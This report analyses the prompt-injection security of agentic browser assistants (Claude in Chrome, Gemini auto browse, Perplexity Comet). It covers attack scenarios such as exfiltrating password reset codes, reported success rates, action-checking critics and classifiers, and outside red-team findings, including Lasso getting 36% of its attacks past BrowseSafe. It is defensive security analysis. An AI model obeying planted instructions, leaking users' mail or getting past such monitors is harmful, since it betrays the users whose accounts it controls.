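Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published on the day of the announcement. Two days earlier, he had written that he strongly expected agentic browser extensions to be impossible to build safely. He credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks and noted that the company did not recommend autonomous mode. Manual approval did not reassure him either, because he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about these risks.

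Attackers can also repeat an attack with little effort. If someone had emailed an attack of average strength to all 1,000 testers, and all of them had used autonomous mode, the expected number of successes would have been 112. The actual number would probably have been much higher or much lower, because the same email would tend to fool Claude in most mailboxes or in very few.

Anthropic agreed that the extension was not ready for general release and wanted to bring the percentages "much closer to zero" first. It argued that its own tests could not reproduce what people ask for, which sites they visit or how malicious content appears in practice. A pilot would reveal real attacks, which Anthropic could use to train its models and classifiers. It also considered browser agents inevitable and noted that other companies were already releasing them.

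This is a reasonable case for a small pilot, but not for a large one. Limiting the number of testers limits the total harm, but not the harm to a tester whose mailbox leaks. Willison's objection is stronger against a general release, where many users would know little about the risk and have more sensitive accounts open. The case for a wider release therefore depends largely on how much the safeguards improved before Anthropic expanded access.

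### Better safeguards in November 2025

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and published results from a new test. An automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5, Anthropic's new model, Anthropic reported these success rates:

- 8.0% for the model alone
- 7.6% with the safeguards from the start of the pilot
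- 1.4% with improved safeguards

The three other models in the test started at 12.0% to 13.8% and ended at 1.9% to 2.4%.

The pilot's original safeguards made little difference here, although they had roughly halved the attack success rate in August. Opus 4.5 may already have resisted the attacks that those safeguards were good at stopping. But the safeguards also lowered the rate only from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4, an older model. The August result probably depended partly on the particular attacks Anthropic had chosen.

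For the improved version, Anthropic upgraded the classifiers that scan untrusted content and changed how the system steers Claude after the classifiers detect an attack. It also trained Opus 4.5 on simulated web pages with planted instructions, rewarding the model when it identified them and refused to follow them.

Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk". It also wrote that human researchers were consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. The automated attacker's 1.4% success rate therefore probably understated what skilled people could achieve, and Anthropic's later tests supported this.

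On 18 December, Anthropic extended access to Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers. By then, users could schedule tasks and have Claude work across several tabs. Scheduled tasks are as poorly suited to manual approval as they were to watch mode in ChatGPT agent.

### Two checks on every task

Anthropic addressed this problem in 2026, when it moved the extension from beta to general release. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two automatic checks that let Claude act without asking the user to approve every step.

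The first check covers what Claude reads. Anthropic trained detectors, which it calls probes, to scan web pages, emails and other incoming content for planted instructions. If a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to be suspicious of the content and, if necessary, to check with the user. The warning does not itself stop the task, so it helps only if Claude follows it.

The second check is a classifier that reviews Claude's actions, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, and blocks those that do not match the user's original request. Anthropic had already used the same mechanism in its coding agent, Claude Code, under the name auto mode. Google's Gemini in Chrome also uses a separate model to check the agent's actions.

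Applied to the dinner example, the two checks would work roughly as follows:

1. Claude opens a restaurant page that contains the malicious comment. A probe scans the page and should warn Claude about the comment.
2. If the probe misses the comment and Claude follows it, Claude searches the mailbox for the password reset code. The classifier may allow this, because the user did ask Claude to look through her emails for the guests' names.
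3. Claude tries to send the code to the hostile website. This has nothing to do with booking a table, so the classifier should block it.

The classifier has more information to judge an action by when the user's request is specific. If the user only asks Claude to deal with her inbox, forwarding a message may look like part of the job. Attacks that stay close to the task are also harder to detect. If the user asks for a restaurant booking and a planted comment steers Claude towards one restaurant, the result is still a booking, as requested. Claude's own mistakes can be hard to detect for the same reason, since a booking for the wrong evening looks much like one for the right evening.

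Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both checks independently. The checks examine different things, so they are less likely to both fail, but an attack that closely resembles the user's task might pass both.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking the user about each step. This fallback is sensible, but it could make some harmless tasks tedious. Anthropic's announcement does not give the rate at which the classifier blocks harmless actions.

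### What the user still approves

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

| Mode | Earlier name | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user approves a plan or individual actions, and Claude asks again before sensitive steps |
| Automatically approve | None | Claude continues while the classifier reviews its actions, and asks when needed |
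| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Claude does not pause, and no automatic check reviews its actions |

Under manual approval, Claude can first propose a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take, so the user doesn't have to approve every click. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work within it but must ask before going to another site. For the dinner, the plan would name the calendar, the mailbox and the restaurant sites, so a request to visit an unrelated address would stand out.

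Automatic approval is the default in the new side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says that the panel keeps a different mode if the user selects one, and that users can switch back to the classic panel. Anthropic is rolling out the new panel to Pro subscribers, and on Enterprise plans an administrator has to enable it first. The permissions guide still describes the extension as a beta when used directly in Chrome, and as generally available only in Cowork and Claude Code.

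Anthropic also relaxed its rule on financial websites. The pilot blocked them, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude now asks for permission before opening one. Adult sites and known piracy sites remain blocked. The same page strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts or investments, and it prohibits using Claude to trade stocks. A user who approves a request without thinking could therefore let Claude open her bank's website, which the pilot would have blocked.

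Anthropic has loosened some rules for individual actions and tightened others. In the pilot, Claude was supposed to ask before making a purchase, but the permissions guide now prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts, or permanently deleting emails or files. The deletion rule covers the kind of harm that Anthropic's example attack caused in 2025.

Publishing was one of the pilot's examples of an action that needed confirmation, but it is not on the guide's current list of actions that always need explicit permission. That list covers changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information into websites. In automatic mode, Claude can apparently send a message without asking if the classifier finds that this matches the request. The guide advises users to supervise closely, or return to manual approval, when a task involves money, important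 files or messages sent in their name.

Anthropic's permissions guide and safety page differ on two points. Under the guide, Claude asks before entering sensitive information, but the safety page lists this as prohibited. The guide also rules out purchases, yet the safety page holds users responsible for any that Claude makes.

### More private data within reach

The side panel's move to Cowork also lets Claude use connectors there, so it can combine the page the user is viewing with data from other services, much as ChatGPT agent did. Anthropic saves each session to the user's history, and the user can reopen it on other devices.

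Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. The action classifier, which guards against leaks to strangers, can also receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep another copy in its record of the check. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This limits the risk both of leaks and of Anthropic keeping sensitive data, but makes the extension less useful for tasks that involve those accounts.

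An integration with the password manager 1Password, still in beta, gives passwords better protection. The user can approve a login with her fingerprint or face, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. As with takeover in Operator, this protects the password but not the contents of the account.

### Results on a harder test

By the time of the general release, Anthropic's original test no longer distinguished between its models. No attack in the test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, three of Anthropic's 2026 models, even with the probes and classifier switched off. Anthropic replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

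In the new test, without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With both the probes and the classifier on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

The 2026 tests are closer to what people use than the 2025 tests were. In 2025, Anthropic tested autonomous mode, while most testers presumably kept the default manual approvals. In 2026, it tested the safeguards that run together by default in the new side panel.

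The figures from different tests still cannot form a single trend:

| Published | Model | Attacks | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| General release, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the best safeguards of November 2025 |
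| General release, 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers | 3.8% | 0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that the results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. With the safeguards available in November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded in one test and about one in six succeeded in the other, so a reader who saw only the lower figure would have badly underestimated what professional attackers could do.

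Anthropic also changed how it ran and scored the tests. The November tests used models without extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts, while the 2026 tests used models with some form of thinking enabled. The model that graded the November results was no longer available, so Anthropic switched to a more capable grading system and reviewed successful attacks by hand. It found that fewer failed attacks were wrongly counted as successful, so part of any apparent improvement could come from the change in grading.

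Even within the new test, the models did not face exactly the same attacks. Some attacks never reached a model because it did not open the page or email that contained them. Anthropic counted only the attacks that reached each model, and fewer reached Opus 4.5 than the others.

### The help page's 0.08%

Anthropic's safety page reports another low attack success rate, less than 0.08%. The test was run on Opus 4.8, an intermediate model, with safeguards on, so it does not measure how Opus 5 or Fable 5 performs. The page describes the test only as an internal one that combines techniques known to be effective.

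The number matches a result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July. That test made 10 attempts in each of 129 browser environments, or 1,290 in total. With auto mode on, one attempt (about 0.08%) succeeded against Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, roughly 400 attempts (31.5%) succeeded against the same model.

The safeguards therefore made a large difference for Opus 4.8 and also for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected users. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 environments, compared with none in auto mode. Opus 5 was more resistant on its own. Attacks on it succeeded in 11 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

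Anthropic did not test the probes without the classifier here, so the results do not show how much each contributed. They also do not measure the safety of manual approval, where the user's judgement replaces the classifier's.

None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, but even if they were independent, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. The ten attempts in each environment probably tend to succeed or fail together, though. If each environment counts as one observation, the upper limit rises to about 2.3%.

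### Later models and stronger attackers

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5.1 with a revised browser test of 110 environments. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, before using them on the newer ones.

The same card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. This applies to the browser test, because the attackers did not get to study Fable 5.1 or auto mode and adjust their attacks, as a determined attacker would try to do.

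In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker improved. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, and 0.39% of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with probes on. A stronger version succeeded in 18.21% of attempts on the same scenarios. Anthropic considers the stronger version's advantage unrealistic because it trained on the scenarios used in the test. Some requests also went to an older model that takes over when a classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk. The tests did not include the action classifier, so 18% is not an estimate of how often attacks on Claude in Chrome would succeed.

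The results were much better when Claude operated ordinary programs through the screen, which resembles browsing more than coding does. In that test, Gray Swan's attacker trained directly on the test cases but succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, even without probes. The test had only 14 scenarios, but it is some evidence that the good browser results do not depend entirely on old attacks.

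Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, which those tests apparently did not capture. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with another system card, which covers prompt injection, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

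## Gemini in Chrome: a second model and limits on websites

On 18 September 2025, Google began offering Gemini in Chrome to desktop users in the United States, mainly as an assistant for explaining and comparing web pages. Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features*, promised that the assistant would book haircuts and order groceries "in the coming months". On 8 December, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described how Google planned to secure these features. Chrome's agent, auto browse, reached its first subscribers on 28 January 2026 (9to5Google, 2026).

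Google's *The new era of browsing* announced auto browse for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reported that Android users there had it by August, and *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India* (Cubbins, 2026) reported that it reached desktops in India in October. On 3 December 2026, Google extended it to subscribers on the cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

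The "Let Gemini browse for you" switch in Chrome's settings turns the agent on or off. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* does not specify whether the switch is on by default. Even when it is on, the user has to review a plan and click a button before a task begins. AI Pro subscribers can request up to 20 tasks a day, and AI Ultra subscribers up to 200.

Like the agent in Atlas, auto browse can use any website where the user is already signed in. Parker describes the model that reads web pages as "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google trained that model to resist known attacks, added a second model to review each action, and restricted the websites the agent could use.

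### Buying a T-shirt, step by step

Parker illustrates the design with a search for T-shirts. With some details filled in, such a task would run roughly as follows:

1. The user asks Gemini to order a plain blue T-shirt for under $20. Gemini shows her a plan, and she starts the task.
2. The planning model proposes opening a clothing shop's website. A separate check decides whether the shop is relevant before Chrome opens it.
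3. The planning model reads the shop's page and proposes adding a shirt to the cart. Meanwhile, a classifier scans the page for planted instructions and can block actions based on them.
4. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of the proposed action and compares it with the user's request. The critic approves, and Chrome clicks the button.
5. The next page includes a customer review with planted instructions, which the classifier misses. The planning model now proposes adding a $500 gift card to the cart.
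6. The critic vetoes this, because the user asked for a T-shirt. The planning model receives feedback and tries again. If the critic keeps rejecting its proposals, it can return control to the user.
7. At the payment page, Gemini pauses so that the user can check the order and pay.

The shop in this example sells both the shirt and the gift card, so restricting the agent to relevant websites would not have prevented the mistake. The critic adds protection on sites the agent has good reason to use.

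### Hiding the page from the critic

The critic receives only metadata about an action, not the page's unfiltered content, so a planted review claiming that the user wants a gift card cannot directly influence its decision. The critic's task is also simpler than the planning model's, since it only approves or rejects actions.

Google based the critic partly on the dual-LLM pattern and on CaMeL, a research project at Google DeepMind. Both keep a trusted model away from untrusted text. They also have the trusted model decide what to do, whereas in Chrome the model exposed to the web still chooses the actions and the critic can only veto them.

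The critic's protection also limits the context it has. Suppose the shop's "Continue" button also signs the customer up for a monthly subscription, which the page explains in small print. The critic might approve the click based on its description, even though the user would object to the subscription. The critic may also miss ordinary mistakes, such as choosing a shirt in the wrong size, if the description omits the relevant detail.

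Parker does not specify what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's label or an explanation written by the planning model, an attacker might still influence the critic indirectly. If it leaves out the text the agent is about to type, the critic cannot distinguish a delivery address from a password reset code. Google also built both models with Gemini, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

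Anthropic's action classifier for Claude in Chrome can receive the latest screenshot, which gives it more context but exposes it to whatever an attacker has put on the page. Google has not published a comparison of its critic with and without access to the page, so it is hard to tell whether Google made the better choice.

The critic can also veto useful actions. For example, it might block a shop from sending a customer to an unfamiliar payment company because the step looks unrelated to buying a shirt. If the critic wrongly rejected 1% of actions, independently of one another, about 40% of tasks with 50 actions would include at least one wrong veto. Most would require only another attempt, but a user whose tasks were often left unfinished might stop using the agent.

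### Agent Origin Sets

Google's second main safeguard extends the same-origin policy to the agent. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in a page's address. It roughly corresponds to a website, though one company's website can have several origins.

In the full design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets:

| Origin | What the agent may do | Example in the T-shirt task |
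|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read content | A website that reviews clothing |
| Read-writable | Read, click and type | The shop |
| On neither list | Nothing | The user's bank, or an unrelated advert inside the shop's page |

Chrome can enforce part of this by not sending the model any content from an origin outside the lists. A person looking at the shop's page would see the advert, but the model would not receive it, so it could not follow any instructions planted in the advert.

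To add a website, the planning model must propose it. A variant of the critic, also shielded from web content, then checks whether the site is relevant to the task. The same check applies when a page tries to send the agent to a new origin. The user can share other open pages with Gemini as context, but this does not let the planning model add new origins without approval.

Chrome also has a fixed rule that limits model-generated URLs to known, public ones, much like the public-index rule behind OpenAI's link check.

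The lists limit how data can move between websites. The agent could type something it read on the clothing review site into the shop's search box, but it could not post a comment on the review site. Data from the user's bank should not enter the task at all. To leak that data, a hostile page would have to get the relevance check to approve both the bank's site and a site to send the data to.

The protection is weaker when a task requires private data. For the group dinner, the agent needs the user's calendar, her mailbox and a restaurant's booking page. The relevance check should keep it from taking a password reset code to an unrelated hostile website. But if the booking page itself were hostile, the lists would let the agent enter the code there, because it would already have permission to type on that page. The critic or the injection classifier would have to catch the attack.

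Wang and colleagues' safeguard for BrowserOS would ask the user before the agent entered data from her mailbox on the restaurant's page. Chrome's lists allow such transfers between approved sites without a separate request, which interrupts tasks less but relies more on the models to prevent leaks.

### What software enforces

Ordinary software can restrict the agent to an approved list of websites, but a model decides which websites go on the list. The model might add a hostile website that looks relevant, and the software would then let the agent use it.

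Other safeguards divide the work differently:

| Safeguard | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Addresses generated by the model | A fixed rule allows only known, public addresses |
| Sensitive websites, such as banks | Chrome checks a fixed list |
| Relevance of a website | A model judges it |
| Whether an action serves the user's goal | The critic judges it |
| Planted instructions on a page | A classifier judges it |

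The planning model also receives material from sources other than web pages, such as tool calls. Google separates tool calls that read information from those that change something, and checks whether each call is appropriate for the task.

### The first version and embedded pages

Parker wrote that Google's initial version of the design tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to learn how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. That version therefore did not separate sites the agent could only read from those where it could also act.

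Keeping embedded content away from the model matters even when there is no attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a page that displays part of another website inside a frame. If the user asks an agent to summarise the page and enter the summary into a text box on the page, the agent may copy private information from the frame into the box, moving it between websites without the user having asked for that.

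In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) describe an attack on Atlas that also relied on an embedded page. According to the University of Washington, they found the conditions for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini and two other products, but carried out the attack only on Atlas.

This finding, published in April 2026, suggests that Chrome did not fully separate websites from one another. Google's full design requires hiding unrelated frames from the model, which would address much of the problem. Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* in August that Chrome restricted the agent to relevant origins, but did not say whether Google had added the separate read-only list.

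### What the user has to approve

Google's help page lists more occasions for approval than its original design did:

| Before Gemini does this | The user should get |
|---|---|
| Starts a task | A plan to review |
| Opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | A confirmation request |
| Signs in through Google Password Manager | A request for permission |
| Sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form or schedules an event | A confirmation request |
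| Finalises a payment, accepts terms of service or creates an account | A request to take over |

The confirmation request before the agent visits a sensitive website is among the most dependable, because Chrome uses a fixed list of sites to trigger it. Purchases and messages are harder to recognise. Parker promised only that the agent would "try to pause" before such actions, and Google's help page says that Gemini "aims to ask". The page lists buying something without permission as a possible mistake and says users are responsible for purchases the agent makes.

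The rule for forms could produce many confirmation requests. McNeal reported that Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, used auto browse to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter. If Gemini treated each page as a separate submission, a parent might have to approve more than ten submissions.

Asking for confirmation when the agent submits a form may also be too late to protect private data, which is why OpenAI's developer guide calls for approval before the agent types the data. Google's help page warns that Gemini may share personal information with the sites it uses, but the page's list of actions that need confirmation does not include typing into a form.

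With the user's permission, Google's password manager helps Gemini sign in to websites without sharing the password with it. This permission can outlast the task that prompted it, because the settings keep a list of sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically. The user can remove a site from the list at any time.

The user can watch the agent's steps in a work log and take over at any point. Chrome also marks the agent's visits in the browsing history, whereas Atlas left such visits out.

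### Memory and work in the background

When Google launched auto browse, it planned to bring Personal Intelligence to Chrome within months. This optional feature lets Gemini remember context from past conversations and use the apps that users choose to connect. According to the current help page, auto browse draws on the user's preferences, instructions and "previously shared details". OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent without memory to keep such details away from hostile websites, whereas Google relies more on limiting where its agent can send them.

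Gemini Spark, Google's agent for repetitive digital chores, has also been able to use the user's Chrome browser since July 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). Chrome asks for permission the first time, and Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing.

If the user closes her computer during a task, Spark may switch to a remote browser. Her logins do not carry over, so the task stops when a website asks her to sign in. Google's help page does not state whether the critic and Agent Origin Sets also apply there.

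The help page calls monitoring the most important protection against risk and says that Chrome's safeguards are not meant to replace it. Monitoring is hard for someone who pays for 200 tasks a day, or who has closed her computer while Spark keeps working.

### What Google has tested but not published

Google built automated systems that create malicious websites and use them to attack the agent in isolation. Security researchers wrote the first attacks, and language models produced variations. Google prioritized attacks that could reach many people, such as through social media posts and adverts, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as stolen passwords or payments.

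Parker wrote that Google uses the attack success rates from these tests to check each change to the system. Google therefore has figures for auto browse, but it has published none. Eight months later, Berschadski wrote in an update that the critic vetoes hijacked actions "instantly", also without giving a success rate.

Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the critic stops most of the attacks that fool the planning model or only the obvious ones, or how often the critic and the injection classifier miss the same attacks. Anthropic's tests with and without its safeguards at least show their combined effect against particular attacks.

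Google has not published confirmation recall or the rate of wrong vetoes either, so it is unknown how much the safeguards interfere with ordinary tasks.

### Rewards for finding flaws

Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for showing that they can break through the agent's security boundaries. The Hacker News (2025) lists three results of an indirect prompt injection that qualify:

- The agent takes a harmful action without confirmation.
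- Sensitive data leaves without "an effective opportunity for user approval".
- The attack gets past a safeguard that should have stopped it.

The word "effective" matters in the second case because a confirmation request could hide that the agent was about to send private data. A researcher could then reasonably argue that the user had no real chance to refuse. According to Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome*, Google does not treat strange or wrong answers as security flaws and asks users to report them as ordinary feedback.

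In 2026, Google cut many standard rewards for Chrome flaws after AI tools led to a surge in reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* lists a new base reward of $500 for memory safety flaws, though a complete attack on Chrome can still earn up to $250,000. Berschadski's update in August still listed a maximum of $20,000 for agent flaws. That is enough to attract some researchers, but readers can't tell from it how many flaws they have found or how quickly Google fixed them.

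In September 2026, researchers reported BragJack, a flaw involving malicious browser extensions. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome as affected. An attacker could read the user's files and spy through the camera, among other things, according to *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI* (Cubbins, 2026). Google designed the critic and Agent Origin Sets mainly to contain hostile web content, so a malicious extension inside the browser poses a different problem.

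## Perplexity Comet: outside findings and the company's repairs

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released Comet on 9 July 2025, about three months before Atlas. Comet is a full browser based on Chrome's technology. The assistant in its sidebar could send an email or buy a product, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list could use Comet. Perplexity made the browser free for everyone on 2 October, as PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* reported. An Android version followed on 20 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025).

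### Approvals, connectors and memory

It is unclear which actions, if any, needed the user's approval at launch. MIT AI Agent Index's *Comet* reports that testers never saw the agent ask for approval or pause for feedback, though they could follow its steps and stop it at any time. Their tasks may not have included an action that required approval.

TechSpot describes access to services such as Gmail and calendars through connectors as "strictly opt-in", and users could withdraw it later. These controls gave only partial protection, because the assistant could also open Gmail as a web page if the user was signed in.

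Comet stored passwords, card details, cookies and browsing data on the user's device. Perplexity's servers stored chats and agent sessions, and received the page content that the assistant needed for a task.

The assistant could already search the user's browsing history before launch. Perplexity later let it remember past conversations too, so a user could ask for last week's advice about a difficult coworker. AINews' *Perplexity adds memory powered personalization to its AI assistant* says users can turn this memory off at any time but doesn't say whether it is on by default.

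### An audit before launch

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before releasing it. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the auditors got the assistant to send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server, because it did not treat outside content as untrusted.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits did not describe a retest, so Polley's statement is the only public evidence that the repairs worked. The public learned of the findings ten months after the audit, when Comet was already free to use.

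### The dispute with Brave

Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own assistant, Leo, to browse for users. Its researchers found the first flaw while comparing Leo with other products. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, and again in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, give these dates, all in 2025:

- **25 July:** Brave reported that an attacker could take over a user's Perplexity account, because Comet neither separated web content from the user's request nor asked her before acting.
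- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and introduced a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave tested the fix and found it incomplete.
- **13 August:** Brave tested again, and the flaw appeared to be fixed.
- **20 August:** Brave published its findings. It later added that further tests had shown the repair to be incomplete, and that it had reported the problem again.
- **1 October:** Brave reported that text in a screenshot could take control of the assistant's browser tools, because Comet did not treat that text as untrusted.
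- **21 October:** Brave published the second finding without recording a fix.

Perplexity responded to the first report within two days, but the flaw did not appear fixed in Brave's tests until 19 days after the report, and that result did not last. Outside testers can show that a repair fails against a particular attack, but they cannot easily show that it will stop the next variation.

Perplexity opened Comet to everyone the day after Brave's second report. Willison (2025) noted on the day of publication that it was unclear whether the company had fixed the flaw.

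Little of Perplexity's account is public. The United Nations University article *Perplexity Comet* reports that the company acknowledged some vulnerabilities and said it had deployed fixes. The article does not include a response from the company to Brave's claim that the August repair was incomplete.

Brave had a commercial reason to publicise a rival's flaws, but its account is more credible because auditors paid by Perplexity had found the same underlying weakness three months earlier. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later findings in other products showed an industry-wide problem, not one company's bad security practices.

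Brave recommended that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that a user who only wants a page summarised does not also let the assistant open her mailbox. It also recommended that browsers ask for confirmation immediately before sensitive actions such as sending an email.

The security firm LayerX reported another flaw that autumn. According to *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025), an attacker could reach data in connected email and calendar services without the user's approval. Connecting these services was optional, but users who had done so were exposed.

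### Permission requests from November 2025

Perplexity gave users more control over Comet in November 2025. Comet needs explicit approval before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data from web pages, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025). It then remembers the user's choice for the rest of the task.

The assistant also pauses before logging in to an account or making a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. Evoke Security (2025) says Perplexity's layers of defence include confirmation before sending emails, changing a calendar or placing an order, and notifications when Comet detects something suspicious.

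Comet interrupts the user less if it remembers a permission, but that permission can remain in force after the circumstances have changed. For the group dinner, the user might let Comet extract the guests' names from her mailbox. If the agent then read a malicious restaurant comment and went back to the mailbox for the password reset code, the earlier permission might still apply. The remaining protection depends on how narrowly Comet defines an interaction, which is unclear from these accounts.

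The same update let the assistant work on several things at once. Perplexity reported a 23% improvement in successful task completion but did not report confirmation recall.

Users can also block the assistant on particular websites or turn it off completely, according to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*. Blocking it on a bank's website is more reliable than expecting it to recognise a risky action there, provided the browser enforces the block rather than the model.

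### Screening pages for attacks

In December 2025, Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a model that scans a page's code for planted instructions. Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, wrote that it could scan a page before the user had asked the assistant for anything. The New Indian reported that BrowseSafe had an F1 score of 90.4% on Perplexity's own benchmark, a measure that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real.

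BrowseSafe soon did much worse in outside testing than in Perplexity's own. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that researchers at the security company Lasso used standard techniques to get 36% of their attacks past the model within hours, and that Comet was already using it. Lasso tested only the detector, so an attack that passed it could still have failed against the assistant or a confirmation request. Perplexity recommended combining detection with other safeguards, according to AINews' *How BrowseSafe detects prompt injection threats in AI browser agents*.

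Perplexity deserves some credit for releasing the model, since Lasso could not have run this test otherwise. An open release also lets attackers practice against the detector in private.

In October 2026 the company published a larger study, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), of pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The paper does not name the agent, which was presumably Comet. The researchers started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages, of which the agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000. After removing duplicates, they had three language models examine each page twice and kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of six votes as real injections.

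Planted instructions had therefore become common enough on live websites for one company to collect tens of thousands of examples. Most of the classifier's alarms also appear to have been false. Even if it had flagged all 58,036 pages, only around a tenth of its alarms would have been confirmed. The six-vote test may have rejected some real attacks, so the true share of correct alarms could be somewhat higher.

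The researchers then built pairs of pages that were identical except for an injection in one of them. A detector trained on unrelated safe and malicious pages might learn to recognise a topic or writing style that happens to be common among the malicious ones. With matched pairs, the injection is the only difference it can learn from.

They trained two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots, and compared them with general models. The table shows the results beside those of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model on text. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates, which is possible because the test contained equal numbers of safe and malicious pages.

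| Form of the page | BrowseSafe-Guard: attacks caught | BrowseSafe-Guard: safe pages flagged | GPT-6 Astra: attacks caught | GPT-6 Astra: safe pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML, the page's code | 98% | 1.35% | 97% | 14.32% |
| Markdown, simplified text | 94% | 7.40% | 97% | 15.10% |
| Accessibility tree, an outline made for screen readers | 92% | 5.77% | 96% | 13.82% |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.08% | Not tested | Not tested |

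BrowseSafe-Guard's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught more attacks on two of the three text formats. It also helped BrowseSafe-Guard that it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test, while the general models received only written instructions. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models, which makes it practical to scan every page.

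Even these false alarm rates could be a nuisance. If an agent read 30 pages in a task and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.9865³⁰ ≈ 33%

with HTML, and about 90% with Markdown. Ordinary browsing would probably produce fewer, because the safe pages in the test were copies of pages that had contained attacks and were more likely than most to include text resembling instructions.

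An agent may also follow an attack that it is able to detect. When the researchers gave general models a task, the models sometimes followed planted instructions. In 74% of those cases, the same model had identified the page as an attack in a separate test. This supports using a separate detector that can stop the agent, rather than relying on the agent to stop itself.

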